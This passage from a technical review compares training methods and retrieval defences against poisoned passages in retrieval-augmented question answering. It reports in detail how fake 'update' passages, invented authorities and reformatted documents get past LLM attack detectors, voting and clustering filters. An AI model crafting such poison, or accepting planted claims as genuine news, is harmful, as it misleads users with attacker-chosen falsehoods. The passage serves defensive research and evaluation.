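1. It scores the failed answers on two signals. One is uncertainty, measured by the average entropy of the model's word choices (entropy is high when many next tokens are almost equally likely). The other is closeness, meaning how probable the true answer was, compared with the wrong one, after the same reasoning.
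2. It picks the answer with the best combined score, giving closeness slightly more weight. (The printed formula would favour the answer furthest from the truth, which looks like a sign error.)
3. It finds the point in that answer's reasoning where entropy jumps most above the level of the preceding tokens.
4. It keeps the text up to that point and has the model write new continuations from there.

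Suppose the model accepts the false Chicago report in all five attempts, but hesitates in one of them after noting that the report comes from a fan forum. ReCon would restart from the hesitation and generate three new continuations. If one of them ended in the correct answer, "Patriots", and all three were grouped with the five failures, the correct continuation would have an advantage of 2.65. The model could then learn from a question that had provided no training signal when every attempt failed.

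### Results and transfer

The table gives token F1 scores for Qwen2.5 7B. Token F1 measures the word overlap between an answer and the answer key. Ma and colleagues retrained every method on their mixed data.

| Method | ConflictBANK, inter-context | ConflictBANK, context-memory | RAMDocs, inter-context | RAMDocs, context-memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 78.43 | 74.15 | 57.19 | 49.21 |
| GRPO, inter-context first | 70.76 | 77.33 | 49.52 | 50.17 |
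| GRPO, context-memory first | 79.74 | 69.24 | 58.21 | 47.65 |
| Trustworthy-Alignment | 77.84 | 73.27 | 51.00 | 44.10 |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 74.83 | 78.24 | 56.60 | 52.27 |
| KCR | 82.20 | 74.60 | 59.35 | 46.11 |
| ReCon | 82.03 | 82.97 | 59.21 | 57.97 |

ReCon matched KCR on conflicts among passages and beat every other method on conflicts with memory. Its score on conflicts with memory averaged 82.70 over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.78, so its gain of almost nine points over GRPO is unlikely to be due to chance. On Llama 3.1 8B, ReCon raised the score from 74.36 to 79.69 for conflicts among passages and from 70.45 to 76.97 for conflicts with memory, though Knowledgeable-R1 scored slightly higher on conflicts with memory.

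The RAMDocs results test transfer, since none of the methods was trained on that dataset. Wang, Prasad and colleagues built it from 500 ambiguous questions in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025). One example is when Michael Jordan was born. The basketball player was born in 1963 and the professor of the same name in 1956, so both answers are valid, while a doctored document gives 1998. The average question has 2.2 valid answers and 5.5 documents, of which 3.8 support a valid answer. ReCon kept its lead of nearly nine points over GRPO on context-memory conflicts, but its lead on inter-context conflicts shrank to two points. Ma and colleagues explain how they sorted ConflictBANK's questions into the two types, but not RAMDocs', so the two RAMDocs results are hard to interpret separately.

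They also removed or replaced parts of ReCon to find out which ones matter. These figures are again for Qwen2.5 7B on ConflictBANK.

| Version | Inter-context | Context-memory |
|---|---|---|
| Full ReCon | 82.03 | 82.97 |
| Extra answers written from scratch | 79.16 | 76.33 |
| Extra practice on both types alike | 82.32 | 74.21 |
| Failed answer chosen by closeness alone | 81.94 | 79.37 |
| Failed answer chosen by uncertainty alone | 79.94 | 77.36 |
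| Restart at a random point | 79.98 | 78.36 |
| Restart at the point of highest entropy | 80.11 | 79.37 |

The balancing matters most for conflicts between context and memory. When training included extra practice on both types of failure, the context-memory score was no better than GRPO's, presumably because inter-context failures are easier to repair and took up most of the useful practice. ReCon still scored well above GRPO, at 81.76 and 82.48, when every method could write at most eight answers per question, so the extra computation does not explain its advantage.

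### Does the benchmark test true updates?

In ConflictBANK's context-memory cases, the correct answer is always the original fact from Wikidata. When the model's memory is wrong, it must accept a true passage to score well, which tests learning from context. But no question was included because a fact had changed, and the benchmark does not test whether models accept genuine updates like Brady's move.

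ReCon even trains against knowledge updates to some extent. *ConflictBank* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains three kinds of conflicting passage: misinformation, passages about a different person or thing with the same name, and "temporal" conflicts. Each temporal passage reports an invented change with a future date, such as Elon Musk being the CEO of Google in 2035. ReCon's answer key always counts the answer in such a passage as wrong. But a 2020 report about Brady also has a future date for a model trained up to 2019, and ReCon's prompt doesn't include today's date. The model could therefore learn to distrust any passage that reports a change after its cutoff. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* treats temporal conflicts and misinformation as separate categories, which is a better starting point for training on updates.

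The number of passages supporting an answer is another misleading clue, as it was in Dialectical Alignment's data. At most one passage supports the true answer, so a model could learn to reject any answer that two passages support.

The single context-memory score also combines rejecting false passages with accepting true ones, and Ma and colleagues don't report the two separately. By their account, they rewarded Trustworthy-Alignment for following the retrieved context in every context-memory case, even when the context was false, yet it scored 73.27, almost as high as GRPO. If it learned what they rewarded, most of the cases must have had a lone true passage. That reward also makes the comparison with Trustworthy-Alignment unfair where the passages are false, and the same applies to KCR, which they adapted similarly. Plain GRPO and Knowledgeable-R1 are fairer comparisons because they were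 trained with the true answer as the answer key.

ReCon probably gives models more extra practice in resisting false passages than in accepting true ones. It adds a question to the extra-practice list only after every answer to it has failed, and models seldom reject a lone true passage in every answer. A developer could split the context-memory type into questions with true passages and questions with false ones, track each group separately, and give extra practice to whichever falls behind.

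### Cost, data and the key

Reinforcement learning takes more computation than the other methods because the model must generate new answers throughout training, while supervised and preference training can reuse answers collected once. On eight A800 chips, GRPO took 7.3 hours on the ConflictBANK data and ReCon took 8.6, or about 58 and 69 chip-hours. Knowledgeable-R1 took 24% longer than GRPO per pass through its data. KCR took about 128 chip-hours for a model with seven billion parameters, plus calls to other models to extract the chains of facts.

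GRPO needs simpler data, however. It requires only the question, the passages and a short answer key, while supervised training needs a full target answer for each prompt and DPO needs a right and a wrong one. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5 7B scored 77.7% with true passages and 21.1% with false ones after supervised fine-tuning, compared with 75.5% and 37.3% after Knowledgeable-R1 training on the same mixture. The supervised version answered without reasoning first, so the difference may not come from the training method alone. None of these papers compares its method with DPO on the same data, so it is unclear whether reinforcement learning is worth the extra computation over preference training.

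Reinforcement learning also depends more on the answer key. A supervised example or a preference pair can show the model an answer that admits doubt, but a program that checks for a match gives such an answer 0, the same as a wrong one. A guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.1, so training encourages guessing when memory and passage are both wrong. A developer can fix this by giving an admission of doubt a reward of, say, 0.3. The model then does best by admitting doubt whenever its chance of being right is below 30%.

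Results also depend on how strictly the program compares answers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, rewarding only exact matches gave the worst results of three options, even when success was measured by exact matches. Token F1, which gives partial credit, worked better. But partial credit can also reward poisoned answers. If the correct answer is "New York Giants" and the model repeats "New York Jets" from a planted passage, it scores 0.67 because two of the three words match.

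An outdated answer key does the most harm. Suppose the key still lists "Patriots" for autumn 2020, and four of five answers correctly follow the Tampa Bay report. The one wrong answer, which matches the key, gets an advantage of 2.00 and each right answer gets −0.50, so training pushes the model hard towards rejecting the news. Putting dates on the answers in the key prevents this, as it does for an AI judge.

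## Testing against poison that imitates an update

A false passage can present its claim as news. For example, it can acknowledge that Brady was a Patriot for many years and then report that he has moved to Chicago, in the same form as a genuine report of his move to Tampa Bay. A model that rejects all such reports will miss real changes, but accepting them all means adopting the attacker's claims too. This makes them the hardest test for a defence meant to preserve updating.

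The check against memory also fails to catch such a passage, because the passage is consistent with what the model remembers and says only that the old answer no longer holds. If the supposed change came after the model's training cutoff, the model can't tell from memory whether it happened.

### Five kinds of false passage

In August 2026, *DenialRAG* compared five attacks that each plant a single false passage. It tested eight models on three question sets, with 100 questions per combination, using only questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack. The retriever passed five passages to the model, so the model usually saw the false one alongside four others. The table gives the percentage of responses that contained the attacker's answer.

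| What the false passage does | Four cheaper models, mean | Four leading models, mean | GPT-5.5, Natural Questions | GPT-5.5, HotpotQA | GPT-5.5, MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asserts the wrong answer | 55 | 43 | 46 | 46 | 30 |
| Cites invented authorities | 74 | 49 | 38 | 47 | 29 |
| Injects the answer bluntly, much like an instruction | 78 | 58 | 54 | 57 | 53 |
| Names the right answer and calls it a mistake | 84 | 53 | 44 | 44 | 31 |
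| Presents the wrong answer as an update | 77 | 65 | 76 | 91 | 69 |

The update was the strongest attack against GPT-5.5 on all three sets, by 16 to 34 percentage points. Leading models resisted every attack better than cheaper ones did, but the update's success rate was only 12 points lower against them, compared with 30 points for the explicit denial. A likely reason is that a stronger model can check a denial against what it knows, but to judge an update it must know which source is newer.

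Newer models are not steadily getting better at resisting fake updates, which succeeded in 36–57% of cases against GPT-4o, 80–91% against GPT-5.2 and 69–91% against GPT-5.5. The success rate of blunt injection fell much further between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, from 91–99% to 53–57%. That would fit with developers training models to ignore instructions in retrieved text, which does little against a false statement of fact.

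*DenialRAG* counted an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the response. This includes responses that mention the false answer only to reject it, and responses that report both answers and admit doubt. A short answer such as "24" can also match by accident inside "2024". The true adoption rates are probably lower than the table shows, especially for models that explain conflicts between sources. *ShieldRAG* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter measure, counting an attack as successful only when a judge finds that the response supports the false answer and does not support the true one.

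Still, string matching can't explain the whole effect. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li et al., 2026) presents a second attack of this type, in which the planted passage tells a story about how an accepted answer was replaced. A language model judged the responses by meaning, and the attack succeeded in 61–91% of cases across four small open models and the same three question sets. However, two of the document collections held 200 clean passages or fewer, which made the planted passage easy to retrieve.

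### Why true passages don't drown out an update

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces the update-styled attack, called CorruptRAG. It is designed to work even when true passages outnumber the false one. On Natural Questions, a single bare assertion made GPT-4o mini give the wrong answer in 69% of cases, while two versions of the update-styled attack did so in 97% and 95%.

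Adding more correct passages to the prompt cut the success rate of the bare assertion to 14%, but left the two fake updates at 80% and 81%. A fake update implies that the passages contradicting it are out of date, so adding more of them does little to weaken it, whereas a bare assertion gives the model no reason to discount them.

Filters that look for suspicious text did no better. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model check for attacks, it caught 95% of prompt injections but only 10% of the update-styled cases, and it wrongly flagged 20% of the clean ones. Deleting individual signal words from the false passages also had little effect on their success, so a list of forbidden phrases is unlikely to help.

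Many of the facts in these tests are fixed. One question in *DenialRAG* asks how many episodes a finished television season had, and one from Lu and colleagues asks who played a part in a 1995 film. A passage can "update" such facts only by claiming that the record was wrong all along, which is seldom true. Tests should report results for fixed and changeable facts separately, because a model can become more resistant to poison on fixed facts without rejecting many genuine updates.

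### How to test a trained model

A model trained on one style of poison may learn only to recognise that style. To find out, a developer can test it as follows:

1. Sort the false passages by style, train on all styles but one, and test on the one left out. Repeat this with each style in turn, including updates.
2. Use a plausible wrong answer, and the same one in every style. As Lu and colleagues point out, the difficulty of the wrong answer would otherwise get mixed up with the strength of the attack.
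3. Match each false update with a genuine one in the same style, about the same kind of fact and from after the model's cutoff.
4. Judge responses by meaning, with a separate label for those that report both answers.
5. Give an attacker access to the finished defence and measure again.

The genuine updates matched to the false ones matter most, because they show whether the model can tell the two apart. Suppose a trained model accepts only 20% of false updates. If it accepts 85% of the genuine ones, it distinguishes them fairly well. If it accepts 25%, it has mostly learned to distrust anything that sounds like news. The gap between the two rates can't exceed the total variation distance between the distributions of the two kinds of text, so careful forgeries may leave little room for improvement unless the model also sees the source.

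One hundred questions are too few to reliably detect a small drop in the share of genuine updates a model accepts. A fall from 85% to 80% after training is about one standard error if the model is tested on 100 questions before training and a different 100 after. With 1,000 questions in each set, it is about three standard errors.

*DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) is one possible source of genuine updates. It pairs each query with real search results, and expert annotators labeled the conflicts among them, including those caused by outdated pages. Newer models will already know many of these updates, so a developer would have to collect new results about recent events.

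I found no trained answering model that had been tested on held-out attack styles. Huang and colleagues tested CR-DPO on question sets outside its training data, as Ma and colleagues did with ReCon, but neither group deliberately held out a style of poison. An easy first experiment would be to train ReCon without the invented future changes in its data, then test it on those changes together with real news.

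*RAGuard* (2026) comes fairly close, but it trains the retriever, not the model that answers. The retriever learns to rank poisoned passages lower by training on synthetic examples, including fabricated facts and contradictions. Because this kind of training can overfit to known types of poison, the system adds a filter for unseen ones. The filter removes each passage in turn and measures how much the answer and the model's uncertainty change. Removing a true report that corrects four outdated pages would also change the answer a great deal, so the filter may well flag that report.

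A defence can look almost perfect against a known attack and still fail when the attacker adapts to it. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) combined three defences: a screen for incoming documents, a ranking by trust, and a vote among three language models. On Natural Questions, this cut the success rate of the original PoisonedRAG attack from 79% to 1%. The researchers then changed only the formatting of the planted documents, and all 500 that they tested got past the screen. The attack now succeeded in 62% of cases, compared with 56% with no defence.

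### Answering from each passage separately

Developers can also add defences that sit outside the weights and work with any model. *DenialRAG* tested several on six models, which did not include GPT-5.5, the leading model most vulnerable to update-styled attacks relative to other attacks. The table gives the success rate of the update-styled attack in percent, averaged over the three question sets.

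| Model | No defence | Sceptical prompt | TrustRAG | RobustRAG | AstuteRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 77 | 72 | 72 | 23 | 51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72 | 62 | 58 | 25 | 35 |
| GPT-4o mini | 80 | 50 | 67 | 19 | 29 |
| GPT-5 mini | 77 | 29 | 61 | 18 | 65 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 24 | 72 | 22 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 52 | 14 | 36 | 11 | 49 |

RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues proposed in 2024, had the most consistent results. The model answers the question from each passage separately, and a program then combines the answers, for example by counting the keywords they share. Because the model never reads the passages together, the false passage can't lead it to dismiss the others and can affect only one of the five answers, however persuasive it is.

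The method was weakest on HotpotQA, where the fake update still succeeded in 17–40% of cases, compared with 6–20% on the other two datasets. Many HotpotQA questions need facts from two articles, so a true passage read alone often isn't enough to answer them. That probably left less evidence against the planted passage.

Having several models vote does not give the same protection if they all read the same passages. In tests by Mohanty and colleagues, the false passages misled three different models together, so agreement among them reached 0.96 while the attack succeeded almost every time. The researchers had predicted that the vote would hold until half of the passages were false, but on Natural Questions it held only up to about 21%.

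RobustRAG is as likely to reject a true new document as a false one. Suppose a search in autumn 2020 returns one new report that places Brady in Tampa Bay and four older pages that place him in New England. The vote is four to one for the Patriots, which is the wrong answer. In autumn 2019, the same vote would reject the false Chicago report.

This follows from RobustRAG's guarantee. For some questions, the system can certify that the answer will stay the same even if an attacker replaces a given number of passages with any text. If no single passage can change the answer "Patriots", then a single true report can't change it either. In general, a certificate against k false passages also means that k true ones can't update the answer. Before the vote, a developer can reduce this problem by removing pages that are too old to bear on the question, but then needs dates that an attacker can't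 forge.

### Reconciling passages with memory

AstuteRAG has the model write down what it remembers and use this as an extra source alongside the retrieved passages. The model groups the claims that agree, identifies conflicts, and chooses the answer it judges most reliable. Labels show whether each claim came from memory or retrieval.

AstuteRAG cut the success rate of the update-styled attack on GPT-5.2 from 80–91% to 4–8%, the best result in the comparison. On GPT-5 mini, the attack still succeeded in 52–77% of cases. AstuteRAG also made little difference to GPT-5 mini under most of the other attacks, so the problem was not specific to updates. A sceptical prompt, which is just an instruction to evaluate the passages critically, protected GPT-5 mini much better.

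With AstuteRAG, each of the five attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 4–12% of cases, whatever the false passage contained. We would expect this if the model always answered from its memory and the clean passages, so the low figures don't show that it learned to recognise false updates. The questions were old, so its memory was probably right. When a fact has changed since the cutoff, memory and the older pages would both support the outdated answer against a single true report.

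*DenialRAG* did not test any genuine updates. If AstuteRAG lowered GPT-5.2's acceptance of true and false updates equally, and rejecting a true update were as harmful as accepting a false one, AstuteRAG would be worth using only where at least half of all passages styled as updates were false. If it did not affect acceptance of true updates, it would be worth using almost everywhere. Running the same prompts with matched genuine updates would show which case is closer to the truth.

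### Removing clusters of similar passages

TrustRAG checks the retrieved passages for signs of coordination. It turns them into vectors and removes groups that lie unusually close together, since an attacker's passages tend to repeat each other. It then compares the remaining passages with the model's memory. A single planted passage forms no group, so only the second step can catch it. In the comparison, update-styled attacks kept most of their success on all six models.

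Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, rely on the grouping alone. Their method works as follows:

1. It retrieves ten passages instead of five and removes near-identical copies.
2. It groups the rest by similarity, with a distance threshold set separately for each question.
3. It scores every group of at least three passages by multiplying its relevance to the question, the logarithm of its size plus one, and its compactness.
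4. It deletes the group with the highest score, if there is one, and passes the rest to the model.

GuardRAG cut the success rate of attacks with five planted passages per question from 23–40% to 0–8% on GPT-4o, and from 77–87% to 2–8% on Llama 2 13B. An attacker who knew the method and chose more varied passages still succeeded in 23% of cases on HotpotQA. Jiao and colleagues did not test updates or attacks with only one passage, which GuardRAG can't remove because of its minimum group size.

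A single true report is safe for the same reason. True reports are at risk once many outlets have covered the story, because they are then relevant, numerous and similar, and the score penalises those features. Jiao and colleagues tested something close to this by adding paraphrases of correct passages to clean search results. GuardRAG then deleted 35.6% of the clean passages, up from 11.4%, and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. After Brady's move, the filter might remove the news from Tampa Bay and keep a few scattered pages about the Patriots.

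Accuracy can also hide this damage. For example, on the question of which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in, GuardRAG deleted five false passages and four true ones, leaving only an irrelevant page about apartments. The model still gave the right answer, Lehigh County, presumably from memory. It would have no memory of an event after its training cutoff.

Keeping one report from each group would be better than deleting the whole group, because it would reduce five planted passages to one claim and still leave the model with a record of the news.

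### Certified aggregation

Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, also try to limit the influence of planted passages, but they work with vectors instead of answers. With eight retrieved passages, their method forms all 56 possible sets of three and represents each set as a vector. It then picks the set whose vector has more than half of all the sets within the smallest distance. The model receives a weighted average of the vectors of that set's three passages.

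The method relies on clean sets being in the majority. If K is the number of passages, n the size of each set and ε the number of false passages, the condition is

C(K − ε, n) > ½ × C(K, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With eight passages and sets of three, one false passage leaves 35 clean sets out of 56, which is enough. Two leave only 20, so the guarantee no longer holds. The main experiments used a poisoning rate of 20%, which is 1.6 passages out of eight. If that meant two passages for some questions, the guarantee did not cover them.

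The certificate also provides little assurance about the final answer. It limits the angle by which the averaged vector can move. For Mistral 7B on Natural Questions with update-styled poison, the average limit was 1.21 radians, or about 69 degrees. Two vectors 90 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of zero. A limit this loose allows a large movement, and even a small one could change the answer from one team's name to another.

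The measured results are much better than the guarantee. Across six models and three question sets, GPT-4o judged that update-styled attacks succeeded in 0–6% of cases. Accuracy under the same attack ranged from 30% to 71%, so the models often failed to give the right answer even when they avoided the attacker's.

Tan and colleagues also measured how several defences affect accuracy when there is no poison. Averaged over the three sets, Vicuna 7B answered 65% of questions correctly with no defence, and between 50% and 55% with RobustRAG, AstuteRAG, TrustRAG or PRA-RAG. For Mistral 7B, accuracy fell from 58% to 47% with AstuteRAG and to 55% with PRA-RAG, but rose slightly with RobustRAG and TrustRAG. The losses show that the defences can stop a model from using helpful passages, but the questions were not about recent changes.

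PRA-RAG would probably treat a lone true update as an outlier. With one new report among seven older pages, the 35 sets that contain only old pages form the majority, just as the clean sets do when the one differing passage is false. The calculation doesn't use a page's date or publisher.

### Searching again and checking the source

Voting and clustering use only the evidence that the model already has, but a second search can add more. Wei and colleagues have the model answer from each passage separately. The model then writes a new query for each candidate answer and searches again, leaving out the passages that produced the candidates. It filters the new evidence and combines it with its memory.

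This gives a lone true report a better chance than a vote does. A query about Brady and Tampa Bay would probably find other reports of the signing, while one about Brady and Chicago should find none if the attacker planted only one passage. An attacker who plants several passages could still plant false confirmation, and the first reports of a real event may go unconfirmed for an hour or so. In that case, the model can give the new answer and say that it is unconfirmed.

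Models trust dates too readily as a sign that a passage is an update rather than an outdated page, and an attacker can easily write any date into a passage. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) added invented publication dates to passages without changing anything else. All seven models tested then ranked the passages with newer dates more highly. When Llama 3 8B compared two passages directly, adding dates reversed more than a quarter of its preferences.

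A search system can record when it first saw a page, and that date is harder to fake than one the page gives for itself. The record exposes a page that claims to be older than it is, but it doesn't show that a new page is true, since an attacker can publish a false report today. The date is most useful for choosing between two sources that already deserve trust. If the Patriots' website listed Brady in 2019 and Tampa Bay's website announced his signing in 2020, the model should follow the later page. A recent date on an unknown fan forum should count for very little.

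The publisher is usually better evidence. In the earlier example, half of all true updates came from a team's own website, but 2% of false ones did. Seeing a report there multiplies the odds that it is true by 0.5 / 0.02 = 25. Seeing it elsewhere multiplies them by 0.5 / 0.98, or about 0.51. These figures are invented, but they show how the source can help distinguish a true report from a false one with identical wording.

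Systems can estimate such trust automatically. *ConflictRAG* (2026) sorts conflicts into factual disagreements, changes over time and differences of opinion, then scores the credibility of the sources. Its scoring method did 7.1% better than hand-written rules. Sorting is useful because a system should usually prefer the newer source when a fact has changed, but not when two sources disagree about something fixed.

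The safest choice is to search only documents from publishers that the developer has approved. But *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) points out that a curated collection can't cover every question, while the open web covers nearly all of them with sources of uneven quality. A system could search the approved collection first, use the open web only when that fails, and label each passage to show which of the two it came from.

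A model has to learn to use these labels, and a developer can test whether it has with a single passage. The application shows the model the passage once with a verified label saying it came from the team's website and once with a label saying it came from an anonymous forum. The model should be more willing to accept the passage with the verified label. The developer then keeps the label fixed and changes only a date or a claim of official status inside the passage. If that changes the answer as much as changing the label did, the model is relying on something the attacker controls.
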